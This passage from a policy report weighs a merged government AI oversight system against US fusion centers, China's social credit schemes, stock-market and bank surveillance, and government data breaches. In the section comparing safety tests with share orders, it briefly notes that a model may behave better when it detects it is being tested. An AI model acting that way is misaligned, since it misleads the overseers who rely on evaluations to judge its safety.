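It applies much less to supervising frontier developers. There are roughly five of them, and serious safety failures among them are not one-in-a-million events. Suppose one of the five is hiding a failed safety test, and officials use a check with the same 99% accuracy. They would catch that company 99% of the time and wrongly flag an average of 0.04 companies among the other four. About 96% of their flags would be right, and they could settle any doubtful case by visiting the company.

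The false alarms could return if officials monitored every action of every model inside those companies, because an AI agent may take millions of harmless steps for each dangerous one. But officials would investigate the software first, and they could often do that without learning anything about a member of the public.

The drift towards policing ordinary crime is also mainly a danger with user data. An office set up to watch for AI-assisted biological attacks might go years without seeing one. If it held everyone's chats, police and immigration officers would have many other uses for them, and the office might welcome the chance to show results. Model test results and computing records would be far less tempting because they are little use in investigating ordinary crimes.

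Other parts of the centers' history are a poor guide to how a merged system would work. A merged system would have one operator instead of 80, so it could avoid much of the duplication that Sena describes and apply the same rules everywhere. It would also have power over the companies that supply its data, whereas fusion centers treat companies as partners. The centers' failure to find terrorists is therefore weak evidence about whether officials with good developer data could make an AI company fix an unsafe model.

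## What did China's social credit pilots show?

China's social credit programme had a much wider aim than US fusion centers. It was supposed to record whether people, companies and government bodies obey the law and keep their promises, and to reward or punish them accordingly. The government has never used state and corporate data to give each of China's 1.4 billion people a single score, though many people abroad came to believe it does. A universal score was not even part of the original plan, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021* by Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin.

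The term "social credit" covers at least four separate things:

| | Who runs it | Whom it covers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local pilots | City and county governments | Residents, and often local firms | Small perks, sometimes penalties |
| Court blacklists | Courts | People and firms that ignore court judgments, mostly over debts | Bans on flights, high-speed trains and luxury hotels |
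| Company compliance records | National and local regulators | Registered businesses | Easier loans and permits, or closer inspection and bans |
| Private scores, such as Sesame Credit | Technology companies | Customers who choose to join | Waived deposits and similar perks |

### Points in Rongcheng

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, set up the best-known pilot in late 2013. Each of its 740,000 adult residents started with 1,000 points, according to *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (Mistreanu, 2018). A traffic ticket deducted five points, and a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act, added 30. Residents could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity. Drunk driving lowered a person's grade straight to C, on a scale that ended at D.

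The city's social credit office had a staff of eight. Its deputy director said that every change in a score needed an official document behind it, so the office relied largely on records that other agencies produced. Villages ran their own schemes and collected data by hand. The South China Morning Post's *Hi-tech dystopia or low-key incentive scheme* describes Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in a village, who walked around every day with a pen and paper. She gave two points to a neighbour who spent eight hours installing a basketball hoop and 30 points to another who donated a television.

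The score had little effect on most people. About 90% of residents had an A. Those with the top grades could rent public bicycles without a deposit, save $50 on heating each winter and borrow from banks on better terms. Some residents first heard of their score when they needed it for a mortgage or a government job.

Rongcheng was the only Chinese city where Mistreanu had seen drivers stop for pedestrians. A local businessman said drivers first did so for fear of losing points and then got used to it. This is weak evidence that the scores worked, because ordinary traffic fines might have had the same effect. Rongcheng was also a showcase, and its residents did not want to discuss difficult times with foreign journalists.

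### Rules that went beyond the law

Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, had tried a harsher scheme in 2010. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, explains that the scheme's rules covered 29 kinds of behaviour. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic violation and 100 for spreading misinformation. The county planned to use people's grades when it awarded licences, government contracts and welfare. In March 2010 it printed residents' names, addresses and scores on the front page of a local newspaper, along with what they had done.

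The scheme became a national scandal. Journalists attacked it as intrusive, and some critics compared it with the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese forces issued when they occupied China. Mistreanu writes that the county cancelled the scheme, but Knight found that officials only removed some of the penalties and refused to tell the press which ones. If Knight is right, public criticism made the scheme milder but also harder for outsiders to check.

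Later pilots mostly punished behaviour that was already illegal. The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied the 2019 rulebook of a city of one million people that they call "Meritown" and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that 265 of the city's 389 rules punished bad behaviour and that existing laws covered 66% of the offences.

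The other rules gave local officials a new power that they could use against residents who complained about them. Seventy-one severe offences lowered a person's grade at once, and the police monitored people with a D. A quarter of these offences were political, and two-thirds of the political ones involved petitioning the local government, which is a legal way to complain about it. However, only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had such a scheme.

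### Court blacklists and company records

Blacklists have probably restricted people's lives much more than scores have. In 28 model cities, Drinhausen and Brussee counted just over 700,000 people and companies on blacklists, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' combined population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were people or firms that could pay a debt or court fine but refused. The lists address a real problem, because Chinese courts struggle to enforce their judgments.

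Sharing a blacklist also spreads its mistakes. Mistreanu reports that the journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case and sent the money he owed to the wrong account. A travel app then refused to sell him a plane ticket because he was on the Supreme Court's blacklist. He paid again and pleaded with the judge in person, but stayed on the list. Other institutions have also found new uses for these lists. Some state schools turned away children whose parents were on the list of debtors.

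The programme mainly targets companies, and its company records are the part most like the supervision of AI developers. Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, studied an unnamed coastal city, "City Z", where each department rates the businesses it already regulates. The education bureau, for example, compares a private training company's accounts with its tax payments, and its insurance premiums with its number of employees. Experts then visit the company and talk to its staff. A good rating helps a company get a loan quickly.

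Tsai and colleagues judged this the most successful part of the city's programme, mainly because officials had years of experience inspecting companies. Here, joining state records helped officials check what a company told them without needing to know anything about its customers.

Joined records can still produce a biased rating. Zhejiang was the only province to publish its companies' scores. In the first statistical study of them, *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, the law professors Lin and Milhaupt report that companies with political connections scored higher, even though the scores were supposed to measure whether companies obeyed the law. The difference came from a "social responsibility" category, which rewarded government awards and contributions to causes the Communist Party approved of.

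Officials may simply have applied a formula that favoured well-connected companies. The study does not show that they deliberately raised their friends' scores. A government that rated AI developers could introduce the same bias by giving credit for "cooperation" or "national service" alongside test results. Researchers could find the bias in Zhejiang only because the province published its scores.

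### Why government records stayed apart

At least 47 institutions help shape the social credit system, and many of them are reluctant to share data. Drinhausen and Brussee report that central databases received only 10% to 25% of the records on various industry-specific blacklists. Some cities occasionally uploaded spreadsheets, or even pictures of spreadsheets. Few residents used the local scores. About 5% of people in Xiamen had activated theirs, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou.

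Tsai and colleagues found the same problem in City Z, where they interviewed 23 people in late 2020, including six officials who worked on the programme. By then, 667 government units had uploaded 1.26 billion items to a shared platform. But the courts, customs and tax offices answered to higher levels of government, so the city could not order them to share. The city did have authority over its own police, but they still withheld data. When the statistics bureau carried out a census, it found no police data on the platform.

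Officials also feared how the public would react to personal scores. City Z rated 99.7% of its 6.9 million adults "good", and its officials told Tsai and colleagues that they had not yet rewarded or punished anyone for their score. One official said that dividing people into levels would "definitely cause protests". Another city, Suzhou, had launched a scoring scheme that September and withdrawn it after three days of public anger.

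Much of this evidence comes from the officials who ran the programme, who had reasons to mislead both their superiors and outsiders. Beijing had told cities to finish their systems by 2020, so uploading a huge number of items looked like progress. Drinhausen and Brussee found that even model cities had at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. Tsai and colleagues suspect that City Z rigged its scores to satisfy Beijing.

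Officials may also have played down punishments when they spoke to researchers. Officials in City Z said that they had not penalised anyone for a low score, but a member of the city's data commission described something close to a penalty. Under this practice, police added people who had "spread rumours" online during the pandemic to the platform. When one of them went to a government office, the clerk saw a warning and might refuse the application. The evidence that the system had almost no effect is therefore weaker than the evidence that agencies failed to share data.

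### Sesame Credit and Baihang

The government had just as much trouble getting data from companies. Sesame Credit (also called Zhima Credit) is an optional service in Alipay, a payment app owned by Ant, an affiliate of the technology company Alibaba. It scored users on factors including their spending history and contacts in the app. Its general manager told Mistreanu that it did not give the government data without users' consent. It did take government data, adding the courts' public blacklist to its own records. It also agreed with Rongcheng to let residents with high Sesame scores borrow library books without a deposit.

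In January 2015 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, invited eight companies, including Sesame Credit and a Tencent subsidiary, to prepare within six months for licences to run personal credit services. More than two years later, none had a licence, according to Caixin Global's *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System* (2017).

Regulators feared that the companies' plans would endanger data security and create conflicts of interest, according to BIIA's *Beijing’s waning support for private credit scores*, which cites Reuters. Some of the companies' parent groups also sold loans or other services, and a group that lent money could, for example, have given its own customers better scores. China Banking News' *Baihang Credit (百行征信)* adds that the authorities worried the companies would divide the market's information among themselves instead of pooling it.

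The central bank therefore backed a joint company, Baihang, which launched in 2018. An industry association owned 36% of it, and the eight companies owned 8% each. According to Caixin Global's *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business* (2018), Baihang was to absorb the parts of the eight companies that rated individuals. The government hoped Baihang would cover the 460 million people with no formal credit history.

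Baihang wanted names, identity and phone numbers, and credit histories, but only three of its eight corporate shareholders had agreed to share data by September 2019, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba refuse to disclose user data to state-backed credit company* (2019). A Tencent employee said the big companies might have agreed if the central bank itself had asked, instead of a "lower-level body". Baihang said it was still in talks with Alibaba and Tencent. The companies also had a commercial reason to refuse, because loan records help a lender choose good customers and Baihang could pass those records to competing lenders.

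Later, the central bank ordered more than a dozen companies to supply data such as shopping records and travel history to Baihang and Pudao, a second state-backed credit company, for sale to banks. Some companies resisted this order as well, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*. By 2024, Baihang was restructuring because of technical problems and weak support from its shareholders. A state-owned investor was due to take the largest stake, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Group Likely to Sell Stake* (2024).

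Even a powerful authoritarian government found it easier to refuse companies a licence than to get their data. But there is little sign that the companies were protecting their users. Drinhausen and Brussee write that Chinese technology companies work closely with the state on surveillance and earn money from it. AI companies might likewise resist a data pool that helped their competitors, yet hand over user data when the government paid for it or the law clearly required it. China's generative AI rules already require this for users who break the law.

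### Why most people said they approved

In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people in China online. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Although 43% of respondents lived in an area with a government pilot, only 11% of those people knew it. Many of the others may have been judging private scores such as Sesame Credit, or what they had read in the news.

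Some respondents may also have hidden their doubts. The survey researchers replied on the political science site Good Authority that in-depth interviews had produced similar views, so they did not think fear explained the result. The interviews add some support, but people afraid to criticise the government in a survey may be just as careful in an interview.

Censorship can shape public opinion of social credit before surveys measure it. In an experiment that Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao ran with 750 college students in three Chinese regions, students who learned that the government could use social credit for repression supported the system significantly less, *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022) reports. State media rarely tell people about this use. The researchers found that only 2.8% of 650 state media reports portrayed the system negatively,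 according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*.

Kostka's results still help explain why such systems can be popular. Three-quarters of respondents said that Chinese society had a trust problem and that social credit could help solve it. Few worried that the government would misuse their data for surveillance, but this was hardly a sign of confidence. Kostka writes in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control* that most assumed the intelligence services could see the data anyway.

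### Red codes in Henan

The clearest case of misuse came from a different system, the health codes that people in China had to show on their phones to enter shops, stations and other public places during the Covid-19 pandemic. A green code let them in, while a red code marked them as an infection risk and could send them into quarantine.

In 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Police later said a criminal gang had taken control of several local banks and moved money out through fake loans. In June, depositors from around China travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest or try to get their money back. Their Covid health codes turned red. Officials took some of them to a quarantine hotel and then put them on trains home, according to Central Banking's *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan*.

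The state-run Global Times reported that local staff first blamed database errors. But people who had not travelled also got red codes. A depositor in Qingdao, hundreds of kilometres away, told Sixth Tone that her code for Zhengzhou turned red when she scanned it from home. Depositors complained online and to journalists, and Zhengzhou opened an investigation within days.

Investigators found that officials had deliberately turned the codes red for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. This affected more than 1,000 people. The city punished five people, at least one of whom lost their job, as Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*. The authorities did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer details. Someone must have matched those details with the health code system, since only a list of customers could identify depositors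 among millions of travellers.

The abuse almost certainly happened, because the city admitted it. It is less certain who was responsible, because the city was investigating its own officials. Three weeks after the punishments, some depositors found that their codes had turned red again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that many said their codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline.

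A few officials had a tool that could keep people from moving around the city, and they used it to try to stop a protest. This was too abrupt to count as function creep in Koops's sense.

### The rules since 2025

China is now trying to combine more of the data while limiting what officials may do with it. In March 2025 the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines titled *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* ("Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System"). Under these guidelines, government bodies should share credit information by default. The guidelines also call for combining government and market credit data, and for more sharing between the state and online platforms, which could then restrict merchants who had broken the law.

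The same guidelines forbid officials from using private information, or information unrelated to credit, to evaluate individuals. Any penalty that reduces someone's rights must be based on national law or on national or local regulations. According to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025), the guidelines still do not create a universal score.

A national list, *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）* (2025), sets out 13 types of information that agencies may treat as public credit data, though local regulations can add to it. The list does not limit what organisations outside government may lawfully collect. The list's protection is weakest where state and company data are combined, because a company may hold details that an agency could not have put in a credit file itself.

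New rules on how companies can get negative records removed took effect on April 1, 2026, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. Officials have been drafting a national social credit law since at least 2020, but it had not passed by mid-January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. Without the law, the limits on penalties rest largely on policy documents that the leadership can rewrite.

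The state's share of credit reporting is also growing as state-owned platforms expand and private and foreign firms withdraw. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Overhaul Corporate Credit Reporting With Clearer Exit Path* (2026) reports that more than 40 firms have stopped providing credit reports on companies since 2018. If a government cannot persuade companies to share their data, it may eventually get much of that data by taking over the industry that collects it.

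### Weak merging and quick misuse

The pilots are somewhat reassuring for supporters of a merged AI oversight system. After years of orders from the central government, agencies and technology companies still held on to their records, and officials were afraid to punish people for low scores. Resistance might be even stronger in a democracy with independent courts. The Henan case suggests the opposite, because officials there misused combined data little more than two years after health codes first appeared.

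Officials can misuse data without merging all of it. In Zhengzhou, they needed only a list of bank customers and a health code that every station and shop enforced. City Z's platform held 1.26 billion items, but these did less harm because so little depended on them. The danger seems to come less from the amount of data than from how directly a match in the data triggers action. A small AI oversight system that could make every company close a person's accounts at once might threaten people more than a huge archive that officials rarely used.

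Most of the evidence that the pilots merged data poorly dates from before 2022, when inconsistent spreadsheets and scanned images were a serious obstacle. Language models can now read such files easily, but a police department can still refuse to share them. The evidence is also narrow, because social credit was never China's main surveillance programme. Drinhausen and Brussee found that police systems, such as the platform used in Xinjiang, had advanced faster and with far fewer limits.

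Misuse may also be more common than the known cases suggest. The Henan depositors discovered it because their phones showed a red code and they could check with other customers of the same banks. If officials had secretly searched their chats or tax records instead, the depositors would have had no visible sign to compare.

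## What do financial regulators' data systems show?

Finance is the closest working example of regulators collecting private firms' data in bulk and analysing it by machine. US law makes stockbrokers and banks report to regulators in standard formats, and software then searches the reports for signs of wrongdoing. These firms have much less choice about sharing their records than Chinese agencies and technology companies, which could often refuse.

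Two US systems look for suspicious financial activity in different ways. Stockbrokers and exchanges report every order to regulators, who look for suspicious ones. Banks look for suspicious customers themselves and report the ones they find.

### How an order becomes an alert

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker passes the order to an exchange, which finds a seller for 600, and the investor cancels the rest. The broker and the exchange must report each of these events to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades across US stock and options markets. Each firm gives the order its own number, and CAT links the numbers wherever one firm hands the order to another. This produces a full history of the order under a single identifier, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities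 and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees these markets.

A subsidiary of FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers, runs the database. FINRA says it also searches market data for fraud and manipulation, for itself and under contract for the operators of 35 exchanges. On its busiest days it processes 600 billion transactions with hundreds of algorithms and patterns, according to FINRA's *Technology*. FINRA (2022) reported that by January 2022 it had moved most of its surveillance for market manipulation to deep learning. Deep learning systems learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

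An alert can lead to an investigation and a fine, but many problems need only a phone call. Talib, in *Expanding Rapid Remediation*, writes that FINRA has told firms about certain problems it detects for nearly a decade so that they can fix them quickly. One SEC tool, ATLAS, looks for insider trading by comparing the behaviour of traders who made money with that of traders who lost it, according to Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*. Karanicolas warns agencies not to assume that such tools will improve their work and advises them to check where the tools are likely to be effective.

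### What the joined records can reveal

Some kinds of cheating are almost impossible to detect without complete records. In "spoofing", a trader places large orders to buy a share without meaning to buy it. When other traders respond by pushing up the price, the spoofer sells at the higher price and cancels the fake orders. The SEC's older system for requesting data from brokers, "electronic blue sheets", covers only completed trades, while the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) also includes cancelled orders.

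Other schemes involve several brokers. In December 2022 the SEC charged Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a large asset manager, and his associate Alan Williams with a $47 million front-running scheme. According to the SEC, Billimek told Williams when the asset manager was about to place big orders, and Williams traded first and profited when those orders moved the price. No single broker would have seen both Williams's unusually profitable trades and the asset manager's orders, which would have looked normal on their own. SEC staff said they used CAT data to uncover Williams's trading and work out how he made his money. Both men later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

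This is good evidence that pooled records can reveal something no single firm could see. But nobody has published a count of the cases regulators would have missed without CAT, so it is weaker evidence that the system is worth its cost. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it needed CAT to do its job.

### Fourteen years and a growing bill

CAT grew out of the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged by almost a tenth and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators had to piece together records from many sources and took almost five months to publish their explanation. The SEC proposed CAT 20 days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. Firms have until the next morning to report, so CAT can help explain a crash but can't stop one in progress, although Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy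 After Citadel Win* (2025) describes its purpose as preventing flash crashes.

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges did not declare the system complete until July 2024. If an AI oversight database started in 2026 also took 12 years to build, it would be ready in 2038.

The SEC's 2016 forecasts were also far too low:

| | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
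|---|---|---|
| Events per trading day | 58 billion | About 611 billion in 2024 |
| Yearly operating cost | $55.8 million | Budgets of $248 million for 2025 and $156 million for 2026 |

The volume of events grew about tenfold, while the cost rose about fourfold at its peak. Even then, handling a million events cost only about $1.60. The most bitter dispute has been over who should pay.

The exchanges and FINRA own CAT and vote on how to run it, while brokers can only give advice. A funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 let the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued. On July 25, 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the plan as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated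 Audit Trail* (2025).

The SEC approved cost cuts that September and a new funding plan in March 2026. The same two opponents challenged the new plan in court, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supported their challenge.

### Taking out the names

The original plan also required CAT to hold investors' personal details, but the SEC has dropped that requirement in stages. In March 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman and now chair of the White House AI task force, presented the change as a way to reduce cybersecurity risks. In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the details they already held.

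The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives each customer a coded identifier, so regulators can follow one investor's trades across several brokers without knowing the investor's name. If the trades look suspicious, officials ask the brokers for the name. So the SEC found that it could run much of its surveillance without a central list of names, which it had originally thought it needed.

The blue sheet system still supplies names, addresses, taxpayer numbers and employers on request. One critic told the SEC that a single response could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that a leak of the SEC's own case files led to an internal investigation and renewed the dispute over investors' details.

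A code can replace a name only if someone has reliably identified the customer first. Brokers have to check who their customers are, so the same person normally gets the same code everywhere. Most AI companies don't check, so the person who used false names at companies A, B and C would get three different codes. To copy CAT's approach, a government would first have to make AI companies verify every user's identity, which would create a new privacy risk.

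### The plan to put the government in charge

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers and exchanges would report to the SEC or an operator it chose, and Congress would pay for the system, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

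The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal to move the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) into a government agency, even though it had long called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance. The move would not reduce that danger, but CAT no longer holds names, and the association's members would stop paying for it.

The change would bring CAT closer to a merged oversight system in one respect, because the government would own the bulk data instead of accessing an industry database. Regulators may now use CAT data only for surveillance and regulation of the markets. That limit is part of the rule that the SEC wants to repeal, so the replacement would have to include it again. In April the SEC had asked how to stop an official from using CAT to target someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus", and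 whether the growing use of AI made a difference.

### Why orders are easier to compare than safety tests

Machines can search the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) because every order to buy shares consists of the same few facts: which shares, how many, at what price and when. Joining the older records was still slow and produced many errors, because firms used different formats and often had no shared field to match on. The November proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, because software can't tell who traded first if the clocks disagree.

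Evidence about AI model safety is much less uniform than records of share orders. Suppose two developers each report that their model failed to help a beginner make a pathogen in 95% of trials. One may have tested the model with its safety filters on and allowed a single attempt at each question. The other may have removed the filters, supplied laboratory software and allowed a hundred attempts. The second result is far more reassuring, but a database that stored only the percentages would make them look equal. Unlike a share order, a model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

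A language model could read both reports and point out the differences, which older surveillance software could not have done. But the language model could not work out how the first developer's model would have behaved under the second developer's test unless someone ran that test. Regulators could require a few common tests, but developers might then train their models to pass them, and regulators would have to replace the tests often as models improved.

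Other data from AI companies is already as standardized as stock orders. Computing use comes in standard units, and every account has a log-in time, a network address and often a payment card. Most of this, apart from computing use, is user data. A government that modelled its AI oversight on CAT might therefore start with the data that is easiest to pool, and end up with a great deal of information about the public but little about whether the models are safe.

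### How banks report their customers

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later rules, US banks must report customers who may be breaking the law. They must also file a routine report on any cash transaction above $10,000, which criminals often avoid by splitting up their deposits. If a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash at each of three branches in one week, the bank's software flags the pattern and an employee reviews it.

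The bank must file a suspicious activity report if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- the money comes from a crime
- the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules
- the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose

A bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and it must not tell the customer. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, where investigators from many agencies can search for it without a warrant. A restaurant owner reported for unusually large deposits may have just had a good week, and may never learn that the report exists.

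In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions.

### How often investigators use the reports

Government auditors have found that many investigators use Bank Secrecy Act reports but that most of the cash transaction reports go unread. For a 2020 audit, the Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72% said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, on crimes that included drug trafficking, fraud and terrorism. A 2024 audit by the same office found that law enforcement had looked at about 5% of the cash transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also download reports in bulk, so the true share may be higher.

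There is no equally good official figure for suspicious activity reports. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, investigators asked for more information about a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up request. The banks had an interest in making the system look wasteful, and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank. But the government has not produced better numbers. Congress told the Justice Department in 2020 to report every year on its use of the data, and the auditors found in 2022 that its first report contained no new statistics.

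These findings are compatible because a large archive can help most investigators even if they never open most of the files. Nobody knows in advance which file they will need. Supporters of a merged oversight system could make the same argument about chats. But the government also holds records of suspicion about people whose files have never helped anybody.

The reports can also reveal something investigators didn't expect. In 2007 banks filed secret reports on unusual payments by Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York. Investigators suspected corruption but found that he had been paying for prostitutes. The software and the banks had worked as intended, and the reporting helped end Spitzer's career. He resigned in March 2008, and prosecutors never charged him.

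### Why banks report too much

A bank may face an enormous fine for failing to report a criminal, but it risks almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Its software had left some $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years. When a bank reports an innocent customer, the law protects it from lawsuits over the report, and the customer isn't supposed to find out.

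Suppose a report costs a bank $200 to prepare, and the expected penalty for missing a real criminal is $1 million. The bank saves money by filing whenever

probability of crime × $1,000,000 > $200,

which means whenever the chance of a crime is more than one in 5,000. At that threshold, the bank would report 4,999 innocent customers for every criminal. Real banks don't calculate so precisely, and honest employees may hold back reports they think are pointless. But the incentive always points towards filing.

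The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if fines for not reporting are too high, banks report so many customers that the government can no longer tell which ones the banks seriously suspect. A bank that reported every customer would give the government no information about who was suspicious. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. US regulators took a milder step in October 2025. They made it slightly easier not to file a report by telling banks that they need not write down their reasons every time they decide against filing.

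AI changes the problem that Takáts described, in which useless reports make useful ones hard to find. If each of the 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from 2023 were 2,000 tokens long, Claude Haiku 4.5 could process them all for about $9,200. Useful reports would be easier to find, but innocent customers would be as easy to find as criminals.

The White House task force may be creating similar incentives for AI companies by condemning late incident reports and favouring limited liability for those that report. Too many reports about models would be a nuisance, but officials could ask the few frontier developers which incidents mattered. A mistaken report about a user, however, mostly harms people outside the company. After Tumbler Ridge, an AI company therefore has good reason to report thousands of harmless novelists rather than risk missing one dangerous user. A regulator could correct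 this by checking a random sample of each company's reports and penalising careless reports as well as missing ones.

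## What happens when the one central system fails?

The Securities and Exchange Commission took investors' names out of the Consolidated Audit Trail partly because hackers might steal them. Other US agencies kept far more sensitive records in one place and lost them to theft. A central system can also fail without a theft, by applying one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people or by missing a danger that every other check also misses.

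### Six breaches

| Breach | What the system held | What got out | Time until someone recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US personnel office (2015) | Personnel files and background checks | Records of about 22 million people, including 5.6 million people's fingerprints | About 11 months |
| BlueLeaks (2020) | Police bulletins, tips and account details | 269 gigabytes from 251 websites, with details of over 711,000 accounts | Not publicly known |
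| Homeland Security Information Network (2023) | Intelligence reports for vetted officials | 439 reports, which unapproved users opened 1,525 times | 55 days |
| Telephone wiretap systems (2024) | Court-ordered surveillance requests | Total not publicly known | Possibly months |
| US bank regulator's email (2025) | Confidential information about banks | About 150,000 emails | More than a year and a half |
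| Homeland Security Information Network (2026) | Security plans, threat information, details of suspects | Files with login credentials; other losses unknown | About three weeks after the first alert |

The Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) lets federal, state, local and foreign officials and some companies share information that is sensitive but not classified. One part of it, HSIN-Intel, is only for vetted government intelligence staff. On March 15, 2023, a contractor who did not know the system tried to fix a warning message and accidentally opened HSIN-Intel to every HSIN user. Nobody noticed until May 9, when a team studying how people used the network came across the error.

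*Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (Wainstein, 2024) is a response by the head of the department's intelligence office to an internal inquiry into the error. Private-sector users accounted for 518 of the improper views and non-US citizens for 46. Twenty-nine of the reports contained information about Americans or American organisations, and 13 of those named individuals. One reproduced a social media post with a police officer's home address and the birth dates of the officer's relatives.

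The damage was probably small, because the unapproved users could not download anything and most of the government employees among them could have applied for access. The department's response is more worrying, because its privacy office decided that the incident had little impact without reading the exposed reports. The inquiry later found that 12 of them named Americans but lacked the proper privacy label. Wainstein ordered a message to staff explaining the different kinds of personal information. The inquiry did not assess the effect on the many other agencies that share information through HSIN, according to *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025).

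In 2026 someone broke into HSIN deliberately. Automated systems and analysts flagged suspicious activity as early as May 15, but staff twice dismissed it as a false positive (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*). The department declared a breach on June 4. By then the intruders had installed backdoors and stolen credential files, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*. They had also deleted logs, which made it harder to tell whether they had copied anything else.

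The Department of Homeland Security stressed that the breach of its information-sharing network, HSIN, affected only an "unclassified legacy" system (Croft, 2026, *DHS confirms cyber incident on information sharing platform*). But HSIN has more than 55,000 registered users, and officials were using it to coordinate security for the football World Cup at the time (The CyberSec Guru, *DHS Confirms HSIN Breach*). The Government Accountability Office is now examining the hack and will probably criticise the department for telling Congress late, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*).

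It isn't publicly known why staff dismissed the alerts. But security teams face the same base-rate problem as analysts who search for terrorists, because most alerts are harmless and dismissing one is usually right. Staff at a merged oversight system would have to investigate warnings about the system's own security as well as its warnings about AI users, and false alarms could cause them to miss real threats of both kinds.

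### Many websites with one flaw

The BlueLeaks sites belonged to fusion centers, police departments and related groups. They looked separate, but one Texas company, Netsential, had built them all on the same insecure software. A hacker who found a flaw in one site could use it to empty the others with little extra effort, according to The Intercept's *Hack of 251 Law Enforcement Websites Exposes Personal Data of 700,000 Cops* (2020). The hacker collective Anonymous took the data, and a group called Distributed Denial of Secrets published it in June 2020. (The article's author is an adviser to that group.)

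The files exposed police officers' home addresses and phone numbers. They also included more than 1,200 suspicious activity reports, which exposed people whom others had reported to the police. One was about a student in Oregon who had asked a law firm whether it would defend arrested protesters for free. A lawyer who read her message wrote an anonymous letter denouncing her as a terrorist, and an investigator filed it with the Northern California fusion center under "Radicalization/Extremism". Google had also sent that center reports about threatening YouTube comments, and at least one report identified the account behind the comments.

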